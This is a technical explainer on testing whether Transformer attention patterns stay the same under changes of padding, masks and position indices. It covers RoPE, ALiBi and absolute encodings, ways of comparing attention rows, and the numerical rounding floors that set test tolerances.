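# Invariance tests for attention patterns under changes of padding, mask and position

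## Attention, masks, padding and position encodings

An invariance test for an attention pattern keeps a text fixed and changes how a program presents it to a language model. The test may change the padding (filler tokens) around the text, the numbers that mark its tokens' positions, or the mask, which determines which tokens may draw on which others. A pattern that stays the same is invariant under that change. The models tested are Transformers, a kind of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation and that now underlies almost every large language model.

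A Transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Attention passes information between these vectors. Every layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and each have their own trained parameters. The original Transformer had eight per layer. For a given text, a head produces a square table with one row and one column per token, and a picture of that table is called an attention map.

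Attention maps often show regular shapes. A stripe just below the diagonal means that each token attends mainly to the token before it, and a bright first column means that most tokens attend to the first one. The trained parameters can produce such shapes, but so can other parts of the attention computation. Vaswani and colleagues interpreted the shapes in their own maps as learned, writing that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks", which is true of many heads.

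### From queries and keys to a row of weights

A head multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices and so obtains three new vectors for the token: a query, a key and a value. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, write out the remaining steps as pseudocode. To fill the row of token i, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token j and divides by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key. The result is the attention score:

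s(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The softmax function then turns the row of scores into attention weights:

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(s(i, m))

All weights lie between zero and one, and each row sums to one. The head outputs the sum of all tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so without the division a large d would push nearly all the weight onto one token.

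Take the text "the cat sat", keys of four entries (so √d = 2), and the query (2, 0, 1, 1) for "cat".

| Key token | Key | Dot product | Score | exp(score) | Weight, no mask | Weight, "sat" masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 0.731 |
| cat | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0.269 |
| sat | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0 |

Without a mask, two thirds of the attention from "cat" goes to "sat". If a mask removes "sat", the weight on "the" triples, although the query and the key of "the" do not change. The ratio between the weights on "the" and "cat" stays at 2.72. Each weight depends on every permitted key because the denominator sums over all of them, so a change to any one key affects the whole row. Adding the same constant to every score in a row changes no weights, because the constant cancels between numerator and denominator.

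### Masks

A mask is a table of permissions. Vaswani and colleagues set the score of each forbidden pair to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero. Program code often uses a very large negative number instead, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes. In the grids below a row stands for a query, a column for a key, and an x for a permitted pair. (Some authors, Phuong and Hutter among them, put the keys in the rows, which flips the picture about its diagonal.)

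The causal mask lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Models that generate text use this mask because during training they must predict each token without access to that token.

```
        the   cat   sat   down
the      x     .     .     .
cat      x     x     .     .
sat      x     x     x     .
down     x     x     x     x
```

With a bidirectional mask, every real token can attend to every other real token. BERT and similar encoders, which classify or label complete texts, use this kind of mask.

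```
        the   cat   sat   down
the      x     x     x     x
cat      x     x     x     x
sat      x     x     x     x
down     x     x     x     x
```

A sliding-window mask is a causal mask that limits how far back a token can attend. In *LoGo* (2026), token t may attend to positions max(1, t − w + 1) through t, where the window size w includes the token itself. Here w is 2.

```
        the   cat   sat   down
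the      x     .     .     .
cat      x     x     .     .
sat      .     x     x     .
down     .     .     x     x
```

*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2023) uses a window of 4,096 tokens but defines the window inconsistently. A caption allows at most W tokens, while the main text lists positions i − W to i, which makes W + 1. The window limits only direct attention. A token outside it can still have an effect through intermediate tokens over successive layers, and Mistral's 32 layers give a theoretical reach of about 131,000 tokens. Version 0.2 of the model dropped the window, according to *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026), but the technique is still common. *Graphical einops* (2026) lists a window of 128 tokens in 18 of the 36 layers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, and one of 1,024 in 50 of the 60 layers of Google's Gemma 4 31B.

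The prefix mask applies the bidirectional rule to an opening stretch of tokens, which all attend to one another, and the causal rule to the tokens after it. The prefix in this grid is "the cat".

```
        the   cat   sat   down
the      x     x     .     .
cat      x     x     .     .
sat      x     x     x     .
down     x     x     x     x
```

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the T5 paper, argues for full attention within the prompt on the grounds that the whole prompt is known before the model answers, so a causal mask there unnecessarily limits the representation of each prompt token. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a model for images and text that applies full attention to the image and the prompt and causal attention to the answer.

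None of these grids is part of the trained parameters, so the same weights can run under a different mask. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025), for example, fine-tunes Gemma models with a bidirectional mask after they were trained with a causal one.

### Padding and position indices

Computers process many texts at once as a rectangular array, so a program pads the shorter texts until all have the same padded width. A padding mask marks the padding, and the model may attend to a key only if both this mask and the causal or bidirectional mask permit it. The padding can go on either side, and *TIL*, a programmer's short note, gives the usual reasons for each choice. A generating model such as GPT-2 predicts the next token from the last column, so left padding is used to ensure that column holds a real token. Right padding suits BERT because it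 keeps the special token used for classification in the first column.

Many models also need a position index for each token, and there are two ways to count. Column positions number the columns of the padded array. Order positions number the real tokens only. For "the cat sat", padded to a width of five and counted from zero:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
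| **Right padding** | the | cat | sat | filler | filler |
| Padding mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Column positions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Order positions | 0 | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| **Left padding** | filler | filler | the | cat | sat |
| Padding mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Column positions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Order positions | – | – | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With right padding, the column and order positions of every real token are the same. With left padding, they differ by the number of filler tokens. A text of L tokens in a left-padded array of width T has column positions T − L to T − 1 and order positions 0 to L − 1 (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026, *Same Text, Different Prediction*). For example, widening the array from five to eight columns moves the column positions of "the cat sat" from 2, 3, 4 to 5, 6, 7 but leaves its order positions at 0, 1, 2.

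With left padding and a causal mask, the padding token at position 0 has no permitted key, because the causal mask blocks every later token and the padding mask blocks the token itself. The softmax over that row divides zero by zero if masked scores are set to minus infinity, and it can produce ordinary-looking but meaningless weights if they are set to a large negative number. A comparison of attention maps should therefore cover only the rows and columns of real tokens.

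### Position encodings

The attention formula does not use token positions. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) shows in one line of algebra that, without a mask or a position encoding, shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way. Designers have added word order in several ways.

Learned absolute position encodings use a table with one trained vector per position index. The model adds the vector for the index to the token's embedding (its initial vector) before the first layer, so the first layer's queries and keys already depend on both position and content. GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT use this scheme. The table has a fixed length, so an index beyond its end has no vector.

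*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which acts on the queries and keys in every layer and leaves the embeddings unchanged. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in the plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the position index. Some pairs rotate quickly and others slowly. The dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key depends only on the difference between their angles, so position affects the score only through distance. Most current open models use RoPE, including the Llama and Qwen3 families. Su and colleagues describe a dependency between tokens that decays with distance, but Li points out that the individual terms oscillate. RoPE does not require any particular head to favour near tokens.

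ALiBi favours nearby tokens. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) replaced position vectors with a penalty subtracted from each attention score, equal to the distance between the two tokens times a slope. Each head has its own slope, fixed before training. With eight heads, the slopes range from 1/2 to 1/256, so some heads penalise distant tokens heavily and others very little. The language model BLOOM uses ALiBi.

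Some models have no position encoding. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) note that without one, an encoder treats its text as an unordered bag of words. A decoder with a causal mask does not, because each token has a different number of predecessors. They proved that the first layer of such a decoder can recover absolute positions. Kimi K3, a large open model of 2026, adds no explicit encoding to the queries and keys of its attention layers. It gets word order from other layers, in which the influence of earlier tokens fades step by step.

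### Four origins of a pattern

Suppose an attention map shows a bright band along the diagonal, with each token giving most of its weight to itself and the tokens just before it.

The band may come from the learned weights, if training has shaped the query and key matrices so that neighbouring tokens get high scores. Comparing the head with others in its layer is a rough test of this. In a RoPE model, heads in the same layer normally share the same mask and rotations, so if one shows a band on a text and another does not, the difference lies in their parameters.

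An attention pattern may instead come from the architecture, meaning the mask and the position scheme. If every query and key in an ALiBi head have a dot product of zero, the head does not respond to content. With a slope of 1/2, the third token of a text still gives 0.51 of its weight to itself, 0.31 to the token before and 0.19 to the first. A causal mask also affects the pattern. If all scores are equal, the first token of a four-token text receives 52% of the weight on average over the four rows and the last token 6%, because the early rows have fewer keys to share it. (Attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention whatever their content, are a different and much stronger effect.) *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) makes the same point about RoPE. Even if the scores depend on distance alone, the softmax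 denominator for position i, counted from zero, sums i + 1 terms, so the weights depend on absolute position. Ruscio and colleagues measured attention in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and found traces of absolute position in all of them. The traces were weaker once they removed the causal mask. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained small decoders on the same tasks with different position schemes and found that ALiBi encouraged attention to recent tokens, while RoPE and absolute positions favoured no particular range.

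Rounding is a less likely cause of a whole band, but it can make two maps differ when they should agree. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and on graphics processors that order depends partly on the shape of the array. Kasa and colleagues varied only the batch shape when running text classifiers. In 32-bit arithmetic, none of 226,104 comparisons changed a predicted label, and probabilities moved by less than 0.00001. In bf16, a 16-bit format that stores fewer digits, one prediction moved by 56.7 percentage points. These results are for outputs, so the effect on attention weights may differ in size.

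A software bug can mimic any of these effects. If a program drops the padding mask, part of the attention weight from real tokens goes to padding. If one routine counts columns and another counts only real tokens, a query and a key may be indexed differently, making the distance between them wrong. Li lists padding, cached keys from earlier steps, sliding windows and the packing of several texts into one sequence as places where position indices go wrong.

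These origins are not fully separable, because a model trains under one particular mask and position scheme and its weights adapt to both. When Kasa and colleagues gave order positions to classifiers trained with column positions, accuracy fell by up to 9.88 percentage points. A pattern that disappears under a new mask may therefore have been a learned one that depended on the old mask.

An attention map records a single run with fixed padding, position indices and mask, so it cannot show which of these, if any, a band in the map depends on. Finding out requires running the same text with more padding, different position indices or another mask, and checking whether the band still appears between the same real tokens.

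## Comparing two attention maps

In an invariance test, the tester fixes a trained model and a text, changes one setting, states how the new attention map should relate to the old one, and sets a tolerance for the difference. The stated relation follows from the model's mathematics, so the tester can write it down before running anything.

Let a(i, j) be the weight that real token i gives to real token j in one head under the original settings, and a′(i, j) the same weight after the change. Here i and j count real tokens only. If the pattern should stay the same, the prediction is invariance:

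a′(i, j) = a(i, j) for all real tokens i and j

Some changes move the tokens themselves, and the pattern should then move with them. If the change sends token i to place π(i), the prediction is equivariance:

a′(π(i), π(j)) = a(i, j) for all real tokens i and j

A model with neither a mask nor a position encoding should satisfy this equation for every shuffle of its tokens.

Computers round numbers, so neither equation will hold exactly. The model passes if the distance between the two sides, using a measure chosen in advance, is within the tolerance.

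To test the width of left padding alone, the tester has to supply order positions, because padding doesn't change them. Kasa and colleagues also had to isolate one change when they swapped the other texts in a batch. They held the padded width fixed, because a longer text would have widened the array.

### Changing the input or changing the arithmetic

Kasa and colleagues split the path from a text to a prediction into three steps:

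p(· | x, c) = N(E_c(θ, P_c(x)))

Here x is the text, θ the trained parameters and c the list of settings. P_c prepares the model's input, which consists of token numbers, masks, position indices, padding and the array layout. E_c runs the model on that input, and N turns the resulting class scores into probabilities. A structural change alters the input that P_c produces, while a numerical change alters only how E_c computes with it.

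Their experiments measured class probabilities. The same split works for attention, because the queries, keys and weights all arise inside E_c.

| Changed setting | Type of change | Attention weights in exact arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Structural | Can change |
| Position shift, learned absolute positions | Structural | Can change |
| Position shift, RoPE or ALiBi | Structural | Stay the same |
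| Batch size, or the text's row in the batch | Numerical | Stay the same |
| 32-bit numbers replaced by bf16 | Numerical | Stay the same |

The third row shows that a structural change does not always alter the attention weights. RoPE receives new position indices, but the distances between them are the same. Whether a structural change affects the weights depends on the architecture. A purely numerical change should affect them only through rounding, so a difference that persists at much higher numerical precision points to a structural change.

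### Lining up the real tokens

Suppose a program runs "the cat sat" alone and then again with two padding tokens on the left. Counting from zero, the weight from "cat" to "the" is in row 1, column 0 of the first map and in row 3, column 2 of the second, so comparing the maps cell by cell would match the wrong pairs. The tester should first use the padding mask to select the rows and columns of real tokens, which gives two 3×3 tables to compare.

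The rows for padding tokens can be removed immediately, since they contain nothing about the text. The columns for padding tokens need to be checked before they are removed. The weight on padding should be exactly zero in every real token's row, and any other value indicates a fault that may not be visible once the columns are gone.

When the mask changes, a query may have different permitted keys in the two runs, which makes its two rows of weights harder to compare. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, recommend comparing such rows only on the keys that both runs permit, after rescaling each row to sum to one over those keys. In the earlier example with "cat" as the query, dropping "sat" and rescaling changes the unmasked weights from 0.245 to 0.731 on "the" and from 0.090 to 0.269 on "cat", exactly the weights under the mask.

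The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, so a text of 512 tokens gives 73,728 attention rows. If every row in one head moved by 0.5 and the other heads did not change, the average distance over the model would be 0.0035. A test should therefore report the largest distance and the head in which it occurs, as well as the average.

### Scores or weights

A tester can compare attention scores or attention weights, and the two comparisons can disagree. A constant b added to every score in a row cancels in the softmax:

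exp(sⱼ + b) / Σₘ exp(sₘ + b) = e^b exp(sⱼ) / (e^b Σₘ exp(sₘ)) = exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

The scores 2, 1, 0 and the scores 102, 101, 100 thus give the same weights, although every score differs by 100.

This happens in practice. Instead of subtracting ALiBi's penalty for distance, BLOOM adds the head's slope times the absolute position of the key, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, explain. The two versions differ by one constant per query, so their weights agree. With a slope of 1/2, shifting all positions by 100 raises every score in BLOOM's version by 50, and a comparison of raw scores would report a failure where no weight had moved. (In bf16 the constant does some harm, because numbers between 32 and 64 are then a quarter apart and the small differences between scores get lost.)

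Subtracting the mean of each row over its permitted keys removes the constant. Both sets of scores above become 1, 0, −1. Centred scores preserve the differences between pairs of tokens whatever happens to the rest of the row, whereas a single changed score alters every weight. But a fall in score from −20 to −30 may look large when the token had almost no weight to begin with, so weights are the better guide to how much information one token draws from another.

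If the scores of two maps agree, their weights must agree too. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that no weight in a row can change by more than half the largest change in any score. If no score changes by more than 0.001, for example, no weight changes by more than 0.0005. Earlier work commonly assumed a factor of one, but Nair showed that one half is the smallest factor that always works.

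### Distances between rows

Total variation distance adds up the absolute differences between two rows of weights, p and q, and halves the sum:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σⱼ |pⱼ − qⱼ|

The total variation distance between two attention rows is the share of attention that has moved from some tokens to others. Identical rows have distance 0, and rows that put weight on no token in common have distance 1. If the weights change from 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 to 0.565, 0.345, 0.090, a tenth of the attention has moved from the first token to the second, so the distance is 0.1.

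A small enough total variation distance also guarantees that the most attended token stays the same. Kasa and colleagues proved that a predicted class cannot change if its lead over the runner-up exceeds twice the total variation distance. The proof uses only the fact that probabilities sum to one, so it also holds for attention weights. In the row just given, the top token leads by 0.42, so it stays on top if the total variation distance is below 0.21. This is useful for testing claims about the top token, such as the claim that a head attends mostly to the previous token.

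A common alternative is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each row with the average of the two, m = ½(p + q):

JS(p, q) = ½ Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / mⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ qⱼ log(qⱼ / mⱼ)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to 0.693 with natural logarithms. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares p directly with q, becomes infinite if q has a zero where p does not. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (Fan and Tan, 2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence for that reason, and masks routinely produce such zeros.

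Both measures lose sensitivity when one token receives most of the attention, as the first token does in many models. If two rows each assign it at least 0.8, their total variation distance cannot exceed 0.2, however they divide the rest. Papamichalis and Ruane derived a similar upper bound of 0.14 for the Jensen–Shannon divergence and measured an average first-token weight of 0.84 in Llama-3.2-1B. With a tolerance of 0.2, heads that concentrate this strongly on the first token would pass almost any test.

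One remedy is to drop the dominant token and rescale, but this can reverse a comparison. In an example from Papamichalis and Ruane, three rows have these weights:

| Row | First token | Second token | Third token | Second and third, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| q | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| r | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20, 0.80 |

With all three tokens, r is closer to p (Jensen–Shannon divergence 0.019) than q is (0.032). Without the first token, q is identical to p, and the divergence between r and p is 0.193. The two researchers then took attention weights from ten pretrained models and asked which of two heads was more like a third. Dropping the dominant token changed 17% to 47% of the answers, depending on the model and the measure.

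One recommended measure is the Aitchison distance, which is the straight-line distance between the logarithms of two rows after subtracting each row's mean logarithm. The logarithm of a weight is its score minus a constant for the row, so this equals the distance between centred scores. Like that distance, it counts a token with a weight of one in a million as much as one with a weight of one half. For most invariance tests it is enough to report the change in the dominant token's share and the total variation distance between the remaining weights after rescaling them to sum to one.

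### Two unmasked padding tokens

For example, a query might have scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three real tokens. Two padding tokens follow, each with a score of 1, and the program fails to mask them.

| Key | Score | Weight, padding masked | Weight, padding unmasked | Unmasked, rescaled over real tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real token 1 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.447 | 0.665 |
| Real token 2 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.164 | 0.245 |
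| Real token 3 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.090 |
| Padding 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.164 | – |
| Padding 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.164 | – |

The padding receives a share α = 0.329 of the attention, and every real token's weight falls to 1 − α = 0.671 of its former value. This proportional scaling holds for any scores, because the extra keys enlarge the denominator that all the weights share. Fan and Tan prove it for the reverse operation, removing keys from a row to save computation.

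Over all five columns, the total variation distance between the correct and the faulty row is 0.329, the same as the padding's share. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.130. It too depends on α alone:

JS = log 2 + ½(1 − α) log(1 − α) − ½(2 − α) log(2 − α)

Fan and Tan tested the formula on GPT-2's attention by keeping only the largest weights in each of about 270,000 rows. The measured divergence never differed from the formula's value by more than 0.00000015, which is about the precision of the stored weights.

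The result depends on how the tester handles the padding columns. If the tester deletes them and compares the remaining weights as they stand, half the sum of the differences is 0.164, and the fault looks half as large as it is. If the tester also rescales the real tokens' weights to sum to one, the two rows agree exactly, which hides the fault.

The fault still affects the model. Suppose the value vectors are single numbers, 1, 2 and 3 for the real tokens and 0 for the padding. The head should output 1.42, but with the padding unmasked it outputs 0.96. The next layer computes its queries and keys from vectors that contain this error, so its attention can differ even after rescaling. Rescaled maps may therefore match perfectly in the first layer and show unexplained differences from the second layer on. Adding up the padding columns before discarding them reveals the fault in the layer where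 it starts.

### The numerical floor

The tolerance has to be larger than the numerical floor, the difference that rounding alone produces. This depends mostly on the number format.

| Format | Significant binary digits | Gap between 1 and the next larger number |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 0.0078 |
| fp32 (32-bit) | 24 | 0.00000012 |
| float64 (64-bit) | 53 | 0.0000000000000002 |

The simplest measurement is to run the same text twice with nothing changed. Kasa and colleagues did this on CPUs and GPUs, in fp32 and 16-bit formats, and every repetition gave bit-identical results. Any difference between their other runs therefore came from the setting they had changed. This check is worth making because not every system is so repeatable.

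However, a floor of zero from repeated runs is too strict for most invariance tests. Padding changes the shape of the array, which can alter the order of addition on a graphics processor. Moving a text to another row of a batch of the same size can also alter this order, because the processor stacks the tokens of all the texts into one table, splits it into blocks, and adds in an order that depends on where a row falls within its block. In the GPT-2 classifiers that Kasa and colleagues tested, such a move changed the class scores by about 0.00001, but it changed nothing on a processor running 8-bit integer arithmetic with a fixed order of addition. These errors also affect attention weights, because the same kind of matrix multiplication produces the queries and keys.

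A more realistic floor for the tolerance comes from a change that should be harmless but disturbs the order of addition as much as the test does. For example, a tester can run the text in batches of 1 and of 32 and record the largest difference in attention weights. The tester then sets the tolerance between that difference and the smallest change of interest. If the difference is at least as large as the smallest change of interest, the number format is too coarse for the test.

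In the batch-shape comparisons of Kasa and colleagues, fp32 left ample room and bf16 very little. The prediction that moved by 56.7 percentage points in bf16 had a wide lead over its rivals, so a wide lead does not keep the numbers from moving. It did make label changes less common. In bf16, 30.6% of labels changed where the two leading classes were within 0.01 of each other, compared with 0.18% where they were at least 0.25 apart. Checking only the most attended token would likewise miss large changes in the attention weights.

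The same researchers also tested the effect of text length. They cut 256 film reviews to lengths between 32 and 256 tokens, kept the padded width at 256, and compared batches of 1 and 32. As the texts grew longer, the largest difference in a class score rose from 0.41 to 1.53 in bf16 and stayed near 0.0001 in fp32. Their classifier adds up a score for every token, which probably accounts for some of the growth. Still, the floor should be measured on texts as long as those in the test.

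Two software choices make the floor easier to control. Kasa and colleagues found that multiplication routines with a fixed order of addition completely removed the batch-size effect in both fp32 and bf16, though large batches took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long to run. They also found that it helps to avoid 8-bit arithmetic that sets its rounding steps from the largest values in the whole batch, because the other texts then affect the result. In batches of 256, this changed 3.65% of a GPT-2 classifier's labels. Fixing the rounding steps in advance removed the effect.

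When the cause of a remaining difference is unclear, repeating both runs in float64 usually shows whether it is rounding error, because rounding errors shrink enormously and real differences do not. Zhang and colleagues used this method on the attention scores of four RoPE models, comparing each text with and without a position shift. They also turned off TF32, a mode in which graphics cards reduce the precision of 32-bit numbers before multiplying them. In float32, the largest change was 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ of the largest score in the first layer and 3.2 × 10⁻³ over all layers. In float64, the largest change over all layers was 4.4 × 10⁻¹². It shrank by a factor of about 700 million, close to the factor of 540 million by which float64 is more precise than float32, as expected if the whole change was rounding error.

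The figure of 0.0032 shows that even fp32 errors build up with depth. In a model whose largest score is 20, it would amount to an error of 0.064, and by Nair's theorem an attention weight could then change by as much as 0.032. A single tolerance for all layers will therefore be too loose for the first layer or too tight for the last.

A difference of zero should also be checked. When Kasa and colleagues tried one fix for padding effects, five of fifteen classifiers became perfectly stable because they had begun to give the same answer to every text. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one token is stable in the same uninformative way. Researchers can guard against this by introducing a deliberate fault, such as leaving the padding unmasked, and confirming that the measured distance rises.

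### An early test of RoPE in bf16

The rounding of RoPE was the subject of one of the first invariance tests on attention itself. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, studied LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta. With RoPE, a position shift should leave every score unchanged. The researchers shifted all positions by 16 in one run and by some other amount between 0 and 2,000 in a second run, and compared the weights with this measure:

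D = Σ over layers and heads, Σⱼ 1/(L − j + 1) · Σᵢ |a(i, j) − a′(i, j)|

L is the length of the text, and j runs from 1 to L. Under a causal mask, L − j + 1 tokens can attend to token j, so the fraction turns the inner sum into an average change per query. D is the sum of these averages over all keys, heads and layers. It is therefore mainly useful for comparing conditions, since its size is not a share of attention, as a total variation distance would be.

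Wang and colleagues averaged D over 50 texts of 4,096 tokens for the trained model in bf16 (blue in their figure), the same model in fp32 (yellow), and a model with random weights in bf16 (green). These colors follow the figure's caption, but their discussion of the results swaps yellow and green. The position shift clearly changed the attention of the trained model in bf16. The effect disappeared in fp32, so it came from rounding. It was also much smaller with random weights, so low precision alone did not account for its size. A plausible reason is that random queries and keys produce small scores and nearly even attention weights, which rounding changes little.

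The program rotates the queries and keys in fp32, then rounds them to bf16 before multiplying them. If a query and a key at neighbouring positions both equal (1, 0) before rotation, and the rotation is one radian per position, their exact dot product is always 0.5403. After the rotated vectors are rounded to bf16, it is 0.5391 at positions 0 and 1 but 0.5395 at positions 16 and 17. The difference is small, but a head of LLaMA-2-7B sums 64 such dot products, often with much larger entries, and its errors carry into the next layer.

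Wang and colleagues write that the first token accounts for most of the difference in attention and that the other tokens keep the expected property once it is excluded. The first token was the largest single contributor, but it can contribute no more than half of D, because exact weights in a row sum to one and any weight it loses must go to other tokens. Rounding may have added to its contribution if the program also stored the weights in bf16, since very large weights then have the largest rounding errors. Stored values between 0.5 and 1 are 0.004 apart, while those near 0.001 are less than 0.00001 apart.

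Storage of the weights cannot be the whole explanation, because the scores changed too. The researchers compared the scores between every query and the first token under shifts of 0 and 16, using texts of 64 to 8,192 tokens. The average difference grew with text length. They compared scores rather than weights because a longer text divides the attention among more keys, which makes the first token's weights hard to compare between lengths.

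Rounding in bf16 can also affect position indices before any rotation takes place. bf16 has eight binary digits of precision, so the whole numbers it can represent between 65,536 and 131,072 are 512 apart, and hundreds of neighbouring tokens get the same index. *Scaling Context, Not Parameters* (2025) describes a model that dropped the last digit when it recalled a number from a long text, giving 741811 for 7418118. Its developers fixed this by computing RoPE in fp32 and keeping the rest of the model in bf16. They observed the fault in the model's answers and did not measure attention.

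The LLaMA-2-7B result comes from one model and shows that attention weights changed, but not how much this affects what a model writes. Zhang and colleagues have since shifted positions in 33 models. In bf16, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points for nearly all the RoPE models.

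## Shifting a whole text to new positions

A position shift adds the same number to every token's position index without changing the tokens, the mask or the padding. For example, a shift of 64 changes the indices of a 512-token text from 0–511 to 64–575. The tokens keep their order and the distances between them. Whether the attention pattern stays the same depends on the position encoding and, for some encodings, on how the model was trained.

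Shifts also happen by accident. If a program pads on the left and numbers positions by column, it shifts every real token by the number of padding tokens. This happened in the GPT-2 classifiers of Kasa and colleagues.

### Learned absolute positions

In a model with learned absolute positions, token i enters the first layer as the sum xᵢ + pᵢ, where xᵢ is its embedding and pᵢ is the trained vector for its position index. Let W be the product of a head's query and key matrices. Leaving out the division by √d, the attention score has four terms:

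(xᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀ W (xⱼ + pⱼ) = xᵢᵀWxⱼ + xᵢᵀWpⱼ + pᵢᵀWxⱼ + pᵢᵀWpⱼ

Only xᵢᵀWxⱼ is free of position. A shift of t replaces pᵢ with pᵢ₊ₜ and pⱼ with pⱼ₊ₜ in the other three terms.

This example uses single numbers in place of vectors and sets W = 1. The query has content value 1 and index 3, the key has content value 2 and index 1, and the position term is 0.1 times the index. The table compares the score before and after a shift of 10.

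| Term | Indices 3 and 1 | Indices 13 and 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Query content × key content | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Query content × key position | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 1 × 1.1 = 1.1 |
| Query position × key content | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 |
| Query position × key position | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 1.3 × 1.1 = 1.43 |
| **Score** | **2.73** | **7.13** |

Adding the same constant to every score in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged, because the constant cancels in the softmax. Here the shift changes the scores by different amounts, so the weights change too. Suppose the query attends to the first key and to a second key with content value 1 and index 2, but not to its own key. The two keys are 2.1 and 1.2 before the shift and 3.1 and 2.2 after it, so their difference stays at 0.9. The query multiplies that difference by 1.3 before the shift and by 2.3 after it. The gap between the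 two scores therefore grows from 1.17 to 2.07, and the weight on the first key rises from 0.76 to 0.89.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a shift of t places changes the score between two tokens for almost every choice of parameters. The exceptions include position vectors that repeat every t places, and shifts whose effect on the position vectors disappears when the head multiplies those vectors by its query and key matrices. The proof sets no minimum size for the change, so a trained model could still be nearly invariant.

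The original Transformer used sinusoidal positions, which are fixed vectors of sines and cosines. The dot product of two such vectors depends only on the distance between their positions, because cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b). The attention score can still change when the text is shifted, because the trained matrix W comes between the two vectors and the terms that mix content with position contain the absolute index.

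### RoPE, ALiBi and other encodings based on distance

RoPE multiplies the query of token i by a rotation Rᵢ and the key of token j by a rotation Rⱼ. Two successive rotations add their angles, and transposing a rotation reverses it, so RᵢᵀRⱼ is the rotation for the difference j − i:

(Rᵢqᵢ)ᵀ(Rⱼkⱼ) = qᵢᵀRᵢᵀRⱼkⱼ = qᵢᵀRⱼ₋ᵢkⱼ

Shifting positions i and j by t leaves their difference unchanged, because (j + t) − (i + t) = j − i. If a pair of numbers rotates by one radian per position, the rotations of a query at index 3 and a key at index 1 differ by two radians. At indices 13 and 11, both have rotated ten radians further, so the difference is still two radians.

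ALiBi subtracts the head's slope m times the distance, and the shift cancels inside the penalty:

m((i + t) − (j + t)) = m(i − j)

In BLOOM's version, the shift adds m × t to every score in a row, which leaves the weights unchanged.

These equations cover a single layer, but the result extends to the whole model. If the attention weights in the first layer do not change, the layer's output does not change either, because neither RoPE nor ALiBi adds position to the value vectors. The second layer then receives the same input, so the same argument applies to it and every later layer.

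| Position encoding | Scores after a shift | Weights after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | Generally change | Generally change |
| Sinusoidal | Generally change | Generally change |
| RoPE | Same | Same |
| ALiBi, distance subtracted | Same | Same |
| ALiBi, key position added (BLOOM) | Rise by a constant | Same |
| T5 relative bias (a trained number for each range of distances) | Same | Same |
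| None | Same | Same |

The entries assume exact arithmetic. In bf16, a shift does alter attention in a RoPE model, as Wang and colleagues found with LLaMA-2-7B.

### Shifted indices and inserted text

Another way to move a text to later positions is to put other text in front of it. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "smoking kills", which has positions 2–3 in "Kim said smoking kills" and positions 13–14 at the end of a longer sentence about what Americans believed in the 1990s.

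A prefix changes the positions of the original tokens and also adds keys to every later row. These keys take a share of the attention, so the weights among the original tokens shrink even in a RoPE model. In its first layer, these weights shrink by the same factor within each row, as they do when a program fails to mask padding. From the second layer on, the original tokens also carry information from the prefix, so their queries and keys change. A difference between the attention maps with and without the prefix could therefore come from the new positions or from the added words.

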